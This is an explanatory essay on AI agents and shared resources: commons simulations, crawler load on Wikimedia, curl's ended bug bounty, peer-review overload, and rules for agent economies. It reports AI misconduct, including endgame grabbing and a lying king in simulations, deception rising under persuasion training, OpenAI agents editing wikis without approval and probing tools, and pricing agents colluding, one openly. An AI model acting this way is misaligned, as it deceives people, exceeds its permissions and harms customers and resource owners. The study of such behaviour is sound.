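GovSim lasts 12 rounds, and even Gupta's longest runs stopped at 50. Real fisheries have no announced last day, but agents that know when a game will end may wait until the last round to take as much as they can. GPT-4o and o3, two of the more successful kings in Borah's study, took little at first and a large share at the end, and those runs still counted as survivals.

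The simulated stocks also recover very quickly. Fish left in GovSim's lake double in a month, and even the slowest energy reserve grew by about 61% a round when it was nearly empty. An agent with very little patience could pass GovSim and still find it profitable to kill all of Clark's blue whales. Failures are more informative than passes, because an agent that can't wait a month for its fish to double is unlikely to wait decades for a forest.

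### Familiar stories and exact numbers

Language models' training data includes many accounts of overfished lakes and ruined pastures. Gupta and colleagues warn that a game with clearly stated payoffs may test a model's recall of a known strategy rather than its ability to work one out. They hid the payoff formula, but their agents still fished in a lake, and some started with the belief that they should preserve it for future generations.

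In GovSim, models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, even though the arithmetic was identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is simpler because it has only one quantity to track. Familiarity with overfishing could also have contributed. If so, agents that manage a simulated fishery well might not recognise the same problem in a queue for computing power.

Nearly all of these simulations also tell agents exactly how much of the resource is left, whereas Newfoundland's managers had only an inflated estimate of the cod stock. The nearest equivalent is Borah's simulation with a lying king, who knows the true size of the pool and can profit from hiding it. Under him, even GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 100% to 60%. But the officials who overestimated the cod made an honest mistake, at least at first, and none of these simulations tests how agents cope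 with that kind of error.

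## Websites, open-source projects and peer review under automated use

The lakes and energy reserves in these simulations exist only in software, but AI systems also use real resources that other people pay for or maintain in their spare time. Companies use programs to copy millions of web pages, strangers send AI-written bug reports to volunteer programmers, and researchers send unpaid reviewers papers that AI helped write. Usually a person or company still decides how much to take, and AI makes it easier to take more.

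### What copying uses up

People can copy a Wikipedia article without leaving less of it for anyone else. The same is true of images and code, so none of these are common-pool resources. But the server that delivers the article can answer only so many requests a second, so each request leaves less capacity for other visitors. Volunteers' and reviewers' hours are limited in the same way.

Server capacity and volunteers' time differ somewhat from a stock of fish. An overloaded server works normally again as soon as the extra visitors leave, so heavy use today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply. The lasting danger is that the owner stops paying for the server or the volunteers quit. Overuse is therefore much easier to find in these cases than collapse.

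### Wikipedia's crawlers

Some of the best figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the increase came from crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, often to train AI models.

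Crawlers cost Wikimedia more to serve per page view than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, and people tend to read the same pages at the same time. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from a main data centre. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, they caused about three and a half times as much of that traffic as people did.

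Crawler traffic leaves websites with less capacity for surges in visitors. After former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of a 1980 debate on Wikimedia's site. Traffic doubled, and some connections filled up for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues wrote that Wikimedia could normally have handled such a surge, but crawlers had raised the everyday load.

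In March 2026 Wikimedia announced limits on how fast programs could query its data services, because automated requests were still causing "unsustainable load", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). In its plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation called the changes in its traffic a structural shift.

Smaller sites have fewer engineers to deal with this. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), by the owner of a database of charity donors, reports 214 page loads by bots for each one by a person. Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 of the site's pages a day, enough to read all 1.5 million in 13 days, and had never sent it a visitor. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found that bots had disrupted many online heritage collections. Most operators noticed the bots only once their sites were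 in trouble.

### Why robots.txt fails

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The file can't stop a crawler, so it works only if operators program their crawlers to obey it. Engineers at Wikimedia reported in July 2025 that some crawlers ignored the file and got around rate limits.

Hardin's herdsman bears a fraction of the damage his extra animal does, but a crawler's operator bears almost none of the server's costs. An operator that obeys robots.txt may also end up with less data than a competitor that doesn't. Hannesson's fleets hold back because the others will notice cheating and retaliate, but a website's owner often can't tell whose crawler it was.

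Competition is only part of the explanation. The sole owner of the hypothetical bay protects the fish because they are his future catch. An AI company with no rivals would still have little reason to be careful with other people's servers, because it doesn't own them. Some of the traffic doesn't benefit the crawlers' operators much either. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, estimates that over half of AI crawling is redundant, according to Softprom's *Cloudflare Empowers the Agentic Internet*. Cloudflare sells tools against crawlers, so it benefits from a high estimate.

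### Blocking, signatures and payment

A website, or a company like Cloudflare acting for it, can refuse requests from crawlers it recognises. But bots can give false names, and some send their requests through home internet connections to look like ordinary readers, so stricter blocking also shuts out real people. In May 2025, an apparent surge of Wikipedia readers in Brazil turned out to be bots, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

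A scheme called Web Bot Auth helps websites detect bots that use false names. A bot's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Another bot can copy the name but can't produce the signature. Signatures also expire. Webhosting.today's *Cloudflare and GoDaddy make AI crawlers pay their way* (2026) lists ChatGPT's agent among the early users.

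A signature identifies a bot's operator, so a website can slow down or ban that operator, which is impossible when anyone can use any name. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and it can't expose a bot that poses as a person, because people don't sign their requests.

Signatures also let websites charge crawlers. Under "pay per crawl", which Cloudflare began testing in July 2025, a website sets a price for a page. The crawler sends a signed request that accepts the price or states a maximum, and Cloudflare charges the crawler's operator only if the page arrives. Cloudflare then passes the money to the website, so operators don't need a separate contract with each site, as sysdesign-wiki explains.

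Suppose it costs a website 0.01 cents to deliver a page, and an AI company that already has a copy values a second one at 0.002 cents because the page has probably not changed. If the page is free, the company's crawler fetches it again. If the website charges 0.01 cents, the crawler doesn't, which prevents a visit that costs more than it is worth. But if the website charges 1 cent, a researcher who values the page at half a cent will also go without it, even though delivering it would cost only 0.01 cents. The higher price might pay for new writing, but it is far more than is needed to protect the server.

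Use of these remedies is uneven. According to Softprom, Cloudflare's default settings from 15 September 2026 let search crawlers in but blocked training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements. Crawlbase (2026), which sells crawling tools, noted that in August 2026 no standards group had yet adopted Web Bot Auth, although large gatekeepers were already checking signatures.

Efforts to charge for automated access have made the least progress. Cloudflare has changed its payment model since the first test, and *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reported that customers could only join a waiting list for the new tool. The company also plans a wallet for agents, but Search Engine Journal wrote that "almost none of the new capability works yet". Publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 major licensing deals in a year, Cloudflare told IT Brief New Zealand, but few small websites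 could negotiate one.

### Does this close the open web?

When Cloudflare announced pay per crawl, a commenter in the forum thread *Pay per Crawl* objected that website owners could only choose among "the paths that big business has laid out for you". The worry is reasonable. A large AI company can afford to register its bots and pay for pages, but a student, an archivist or a new search engine may not. The companies that copied the web while it was free also keep what they took. If one firm sets the default rules, checks the signatures and collects the money, the people subject to those rules have little say in them.

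A Wikipedia editor called HaeB raised a related objection in a comment below the article by Mueller and colleagues. HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia offered bulk downloads of its text but had not offered them for its media files for over a decade, so people who wanted all the images had no approved way to get them. HaeB also defended the "right to fork", the freedom to copy an entire wiki and start a rival if the foundation goes astray.

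Wikimedia's updated rules limited bots to 25 megabits a second when downloading media. At that rate, a bot would need more than four years to copy all 144 million of its files if they averaged 3 megabytes each.

Free bulk downloads are the most suitable remedy, because they give anyone the text without the server load of fetching it page by page. But they aren't enough without some enforcement. Birgit Mueller replied to HaeB that crawlers also took material already available in bulk, and suggested that their operators wanted one tool that worked on every site.

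Copying could still hurt Wikipedia indirectly. *Computing* reports that human page views fell by 8% between March and August 2025 compared with a year earlier, and that the Wikimedia Foundation partly blamed search engines' AI summaries. Wikipedia's donors and new editors come from its readers, so fewer readers could eventually mean less new text, even though the existing text stays intact. *Mining the commons*, in *Internet Policy Review*, says donors are also unwittingly subsidising AI training. An 8% fall in page views is weak evidence that people are writing less for Wikipedia.

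### Agents that nobody had approved

In October 2026 Wikimedia described activity that looked more like agents making their own choices than ordinary crawlers doing what engineers programmed them to do. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that Wikimedia attributed millions of automated requests and page visits to OpenAI's agents. The agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikimedia's database of facts. Wikimedia suspected that these queries had contributed to a partial outage of the service in May.

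The agents had also edited wikis, mostly on practice pages, without the approval that Wikimedia requires for bots. Some appear to have tried to use Wikimedia's tools to reach other websites. Others wrote notes about their tasks in a public notepad, though Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had used the notes to coordinate.

Somebody presumably gave these agents their tasks, but it seems unlikely that anyone told them to keep notes on a charity's website. This makes the problem harder to prevent than ordinary crawling, because a company can decide how often its crawler visits Wikipedia but may not know in advance which services an agent will use to finish a job. The case is good evidence that agents can strain a shared resource even when no person chose it as a target, but weak evidence about rivalry between agents, since Wikimedia linked all of them to one company.

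### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. In 2019 the project began to pay people who reported security flaws in it. The Stack reports that the bounty uncovered about 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000, or roughly $1,150 per flaw.

Then people began submitting chatbot-written reports to curl. In *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, curl's founder, Stenberg, describes long, elaborate reports about flaws and functions that did not exist. Fewer than one report in twenty was valid, but volunteers had to check them all to find the valid ones.

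The reward encouraged people to send AI-written reports even if most were wrong. Suppose only one such report in a hundred is right. At $1,150 a flaw, each report earns its sender $11.50 on average for a few minutes' work. If a volunteer needs two hours to check a report, volunteers work 200 hours for each real flaw they find. AI-written code creates a similar imbalance, because somebody has to read each proposed change before accepting it. Any mistake the reader misses ends up in the program.

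Stenberg tried milder remedies first, according to LWN, a Linux news site. He added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that bounty payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

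The curl project moved its reports off HackerOne, which had hosted its bug bounty. It still welcomed valid reports but threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Without the money, people have less reason to invent a flaw, though they may still want the credit. Stenberg expected people to keep submitting such reports as long as AI was marketed as able to find bugs.

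Of the digital cases, curl's bounty most resembles Hardin's pasture. Anyone could send a report in the hope of a reward, and together the senders overwhelmed the volunteers until everyone lost the bounty, including careful researchers. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. He saw the people who chose to send bad reports as the real problem.

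### Papers are cheap and reviews are not

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it. These reviewers are rarely paid, and many are graduate students or junior staff (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). AI has made papers much quicker to write. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and volunteer moderators.

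The number of reviewers can grow along with the number of papers. AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. It also tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, so there were about a third fewer papers per member. The new reviewers may not have been as good as the old ones.

A smaller field can't recruit reviewers so easily. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in both 2025 and 2026. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had already grown by 50% and 66% in a year, and submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had tripled to 60,000. STOC's committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI lets people make progress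 on important problems without understanding them.

After long debates, the committee voted for several experiments for 2027:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors' names and papers are public, so that people have to stand behind their work and won't send in unfinished drafts.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI but must disclose it.

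Preparing the talk takes authors time. Someone who understands the paper can probably do it in a day, while someone who produced the paper with a few prompts has to learn it first. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, approved of this extra work but worried that reviewers would mark down people who aren't native speakers of English. That could happen, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the talks, and 1,665 talks would last about 700 hours.

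In early November 2026, the public list of STOC submissions had more than twice the usual number of papers, and more than the committee had forecast. The committee has 99 members, so the load rises from about 8 papers per member to 17, before outside reviewers help. The final number may be lower, because papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

There might have been even more papers without the rules, so the flood doesn't prove that the rules failed. But a limit of five papers per author does little about growth in the number of authors. If 1,665 people each submitted one paper, all of them would be within the limit. A fishery that limited each boat's catch but admitted any number of boats would have the same weakness.

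arXiv's own limit, introduced in October 2026, is stricter but easier to avoid. Each person may submit two papers a month, and rejected ones count, according to Avasthi (2026). The limit applies only to the person who uploads the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to take turns. The two sets of rules also fit together badly. STOC required every paper to be on arXiv by its deadline of 2 November, so a sole author who started uploading five papers in October could have posted only four in time.

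Avasthi objects that arXiv now lets its moderators' time limit how much science gets published, even when AI has helped people do more good research. Posting a paper takes nothing away from other papers, so the limit makes sense only to protect the people who check submissions. AI may save those people some time. Fortnow writes that recent models have become much better at checking proofs, which would leave reviewers free to judge whether a result matters.

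STOC's authors, reviewers and readers are largely the same people, which gives it an advantage over Wikimedia and curl. Authors who overload the reviewers may suffer from it themselves. In the past, authors mostly held back weak papers without being told to, because they knew the conference's standards. The committee fears that newcomers with AI tools won't know those standards.

Researchers also submit many papers because employers count them. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count". He also expects that once employers judge candidates by their AI disclosures, authors will word those disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, much as people stopped ticking the box on curl's form. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, and any number of earlier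 ones. Like the end of curl's bounty, this would reduce the reward for submitting more, but careful researchers would still get credit for their best work.

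## Which institutions could work for economies of AI agents

Agents belonging to different people and companies are starting to trade and bargain with one another. A website can slow down a crawler, but an economy of agents would need rules about prices, contracts, fraud and shared resources such as computing power. Pessimists doubt such rules would last.

### Why pessimists expect the rules to erode

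The writer Scott Alexander made the general case in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, those who do so win, and the others must follow or fail. Once everyone has followed, nobody has an advantage and all have lost what they sacrificed. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters it, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use one, each earns $700, but if a single farm switches its filter off, it earns $999.

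Alexander accepted that a law with penalties would solve this. But lawmakers and regulators also compete for votes, donations and jobs, so the same pressure can weaken the law. He also argued that technology removes other limits. Employers treat workers decently partly because they need them. People take decades to raise children, whereas anyone can copy a program in moments.

Nintil's blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, calls this too pessimistic and suggests the outcome changes if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. That change would not be enough in the fish-farm example. Switching off the filter leaves the owner $299 better off and costs the others $999 in total, so he would leave it on only if he cared about their losses at least about 30% as much as his own.

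*From Firms to Computation* (2025) suggests a better reply by treating Ostrom's design principles as ways to change which behaviour competition rewards. If the farms fine any member $400 for each month it doesn't filter, a farm that cheats earns $599 and the others earn $699. Competition then supports the rule as long as somebody collects the fine.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people might lose their influence over governments and companies. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, as well as on their votes and purchases. If AI does most of the work, strikes put less pressure on employers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that closely supervise their AI may lose to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on lobbying for weaker rules.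 All of this could happen without an AI system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, and they write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for the mechanisms they leave out. Past cases also suggest that erosion need not be permanent. Brazil stopped enforcing its forest laws after one election and resumed after the next. But that recovery depended on voters' power to replace a government, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that kind of power.

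### Training models to win customers and votes

There is some direct evidence that pressure to win can make AI less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the readers' reasons. They then set the trained models against the untrained ones on new material and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims. These are the results of the second method:

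| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

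Five of the six rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Qwen's rate on social media nearly tripled, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across all their measures, results worsened in nine of ten comparisons.

The paper's headline figures are less reliable than its table. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures combine results from two models. Most of the rises also start from a low level. For example, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,000, while its sales barely improved.

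Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the advantage was not limited to simulated customers. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to win approval can weaken the effect of an instruction to be honest. It doesn't test an enforced rule, because the models faced no penalty for false claims.

A company that keeps its agents honest may still lose business to one that doesn't. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) compares this to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, the other ten come home with a catch, and next time fewer captains have a reason to turn back. Bariach and Law conclude that developers can't make an economy safe by improving one model at a time if nothing in that economy rewards restraint.

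### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, give the most detailed institutional answer in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which agents trade with one another. They expect one to emerge by accident, with little to stop its problems from spreading. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading sent US share prices plunging and largely back up within about half an hour.

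Their main safeguard, which is untested, is a partial barrier between the agents' markets and the human economy. Agents could trade in their own currency, with limits and human checks on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would do less damage to the human economy. A complete barrier would prevent agents from doing anything useful for people. Even a partial barrier would require many companies to agree, and each might profit by letting its own agents trade freely.

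Tomašev and colleagues propose auctioning scarce resources, such as computing time and data, and giving each person's agent the same budget of a special currency to bid with. Suppose Ana's agent spends 80 of its 100 credits on fast computing tonight, and Ben's spends 60 on a dataset. If neither would swap their purchase and remaining credits for the other's, the division passes what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the "envy test". Small trials of auctions between pairs of agents have gone well, so the idea is partly tested.

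But equal budgets don't give people equal agents. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic's Claude models traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two simulated runs, a stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65 and a weaker one sold it for $38. People with the weaker model did worse overall but rated their deals almost as fair as people with the stronger model did, because they couldn't see what the other model would have got them.

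The plan also relies on reputation. A marketplace could sign a digital certificate stating that a seller has completed its past deals, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before trading. Regulators could cancel the certificates of agents that broke the rules. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) separates how good a record is from how much evidence supports it, and assumes that both bring in business. If so, an operator who abandons a bad name loses something, since a new name has no history. But the operator could build up several names at once and give one up when cheating is profitable enough. These certificates have not been tested as a way to keep agents honest.

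Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that theory isn't enough and call for small supervised trials, such as running a university's electricity grid or sharing irrigation water in one farming district.

### Who would make the rules

Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would rather divide the powers of government among different institutions, as existing markets do. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes one such division, in which agents would make the laws, software would carry them out, and humans would judge disputes. Every agent would be traceable to a human principal. The paper includes an experiment in a simulated commons, which tests the proposal only partly at best.

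Industry has moved before regulators. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that a 40-member body governs the standard that agents use to spend money, while the US government had issued no rules by late August. In October, four British regulators explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), the US commodities regulator was still asking whether its framework covers trades by agents, and scheduled a public discussion for 28 October.

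Platforms can also decide whose agents to admit. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that an agent working inside a customer's account may be acting for the customer, so the platform should not automatically treat it as an outside business asking for access. If a platform is allowed to admit only its own agent, customers can't switch to one that serves them better without giving up their accounts.

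### Ostrom's principles when the users are agents

Each of Ostrom's eight principles has a possible counterpart for AI agents. A counterpart counts as tested only if someone has measured its effect on agents in real use, and as partly tested if the evidence comes from simulations, human markets or real use without a comparison.

| Ostrom's principle | Possible counterpart for agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
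| Clear boundaries | Signed identities that belong to a principal | Partly tested |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Metered charges and auctions | Partly tested |
| Users can help to change the rules | Votes by agents or principals | Partly tested |
| Somebody keeps watch and answers to the users | Logs and automated overseers | Partly tested |
| Penalties start small and grow | Limits, suspension, then damages from the principal | Partly tested |
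| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Automated rulings with appeal to a person | Untested |
| Government accepts the right to organise | Agent markets that run themselves under a regulator | Untested |
| Small groups sit inside bigger ones | Many linked governing centres | Partly tested |

Copying is the main threat to boundaries. Counting members works for a village, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes. Suppose ten companies each register one agent and share a pool of computing time, with one share per agent. If one company registers 90 more copies, it holds 91 of the 100 shares. Membership therefore has to belong to the principal, the person or company the agent acts for. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a unique person, through an iris scan or vouching by people already verified. That works less well for companies,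 which can set up subsidiaries to gain more shares.

Software can meter every request, so charging in proportion to use is easier than it was for irrigation water. Speed is a harder problem. If the first agent to arrive gets the resource, owners will spend money to arrive a few thousandths of a second earlier. A batch auction removes that advantage by collecting bids for a short interval and settling them together. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews batch auctions in financial markets and notes that they make prices slower to reflect new information. Aldridge also finds that agents have standards for finding and paying one another but no standard for allocating scarce resources.

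Giving users a say is harder. If every agent has a vote, an operator can gain votes by copying agents. If only principals vote, they can't keep up with their agents. Valencia's water court meets once a week, and an agent that makes one deal a second would make 604,800 deals between sittings. People could write the rules in advance and have software pause the market when something unexpected happens, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as unexpected. Voting helped some simulated groups sustain their lake for longer, but the voters were agents, so the result is weak evidence about voting by principals.

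Logs make monitoring much easier. Guarding took up villagers' time in Japan, whereas a server can record every request as it arrives. But only software can read the logs fast enough. If each software overseer misses one violation in ten, three with unrelated weaknesses would together miss only one in a thousand, but three copies of the same model might still miss one in ten. Checking agents one at a time can also miss what they do together. Baronchelli and his colleagues found that groups of language models could develop a strong shared preference for one name even when no single model favoured it.

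Who keeps the logs also matters. Cox and colleagues found that communities succeeded far more often when their monitors were users or answered to users. A platform that monitors its customers' agents answers mainly to its owners rather than to those customers.

Penalties have to reach an agent's operator. Suspending an agent achieves little if its operator can start another one, and a fine changes the operator's behaviour only if the operator pays it. Offenders in Brazil never paid most of their forest fines, which suggests collecting a deposit from operators before their agents may trade. When many agents cause harm together, it may be impossible to identify the one at fault. Tomašev and colleagues would hold the whole group accountable as a single body, somewhat as the law treats a company. A court would still have to decide how to divide the penalty among the group's owners.

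They propose three levels for handling disputes. Automated overseers would flag suspicious deals, a second automated system could freeze an account while it gathered evidence, and human experts would hear only the difficult cases. This would be fast and cheap, but a wrongly frozen account could lose thousands of deals before a person reviewed the case. The plan also assumes that both sides accept the same court, and Baronchelli doubts they will when they use different platforms.

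Governments can recognise a market's right to run itself only if somebody is in charge of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems with a single owner, federations with a common framework, systems whose many participants develop the rules together, and open environments with no central authority. A regulator can deal with an owner or a federation much as Japan's government deals with fishing cooperatives. In an open environment, the regulator has nobody to recognise and would have to regulate each principal directly.

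Researchers have begun to simulate nested governance. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) puts 30 language-model agents in a world where they can set up governing centres, join them and leave if a centre exploits them. The freedom to leave puts some pressure on bad rulers, but it could also let agents move to whichever centre has the weakest rules, which is the kind of race Alexander described.

Even together, Ostrom's eight principles may leave a gap. *Governance by Design* (2026) compares them with 16 functions of a society's institutions, based on a scheme by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The principles cover eight of these functions, but none in the part of the scheme that Parsons associated with passing on shared values. The villagers Ostrom studied had grown up with their neighbours and could take such values for granted, but agents from competing companies may have little in common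 beyond their training data.

### When agents cooperate against everyone else

All of these rules help a group's members restrain themselves, which isn't always good for people outside the group. Fishers who catch less leave more fish in the sea, but customers pay more when sellers avoid undercutting one another. A similar threat sustains cooperation in both cases, since cheating could set off a race to overfish or a price war.

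In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Such programs typically need long training, which limits their use, but language models don't need it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see its rival's past prices and leave notes for itself. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and sometimes more than a monopolist would, although nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes and reran the market from that point, prices rose.

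Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and tested three remedies. The product cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. Agents charged an average of 1.73 when a prompt warned them not to undermine profitability, and 1.40 when it reminded them that they would sell more at lower prices.

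Garra then tried each remedy on both prompts. Under the first prompt, telling the agents that someone was monitoring the market lowered the price to 1.58. Deducting damages from their profits, in proportion to how far and how long they had overcharged, lowered it to 1.51, even though nobody told the agents about the deduction. Adding a third seller that chose prices at random lowered it to 1.33, slightly below the competitive level for that market. All three remedies are only partly tested, since Garra used one model and ran each combination of prompt and remedy seven times. Damages look the most practical, because a regulator can't easily supply an extra seller. They also fit an older model of human cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel eventually settles on.

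Collusion is harder with more sellers, as Hannesson's calculations would suggest. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents took 195 rounds on average to settle into high prices, three took 208 and four took 542. Five agents never did so in ten runs of 1,000 rounds. Having many participants therefore protects customers, but it makes it harder for users to look after a shared resource.

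What agents can see also affects how they compete. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their plans about every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. In some mixed markets, though, one agent held its price high and the other profited by staying just below it, so limiting what agents see is only a partial remedy. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its prompt can miss the cause of high prices.

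Agents may also fix prices openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated business test by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". A log would expose that kind of agreement, but not two agents that had merely learned not to undercut each other.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) looks for AI counterparts to the measures authorities use against human cartels. Those authorities will sometimes have to decide whether a group is protecting a resource or its profits, and an agreement can appear to do both, as Brazil's soy moratorium did.
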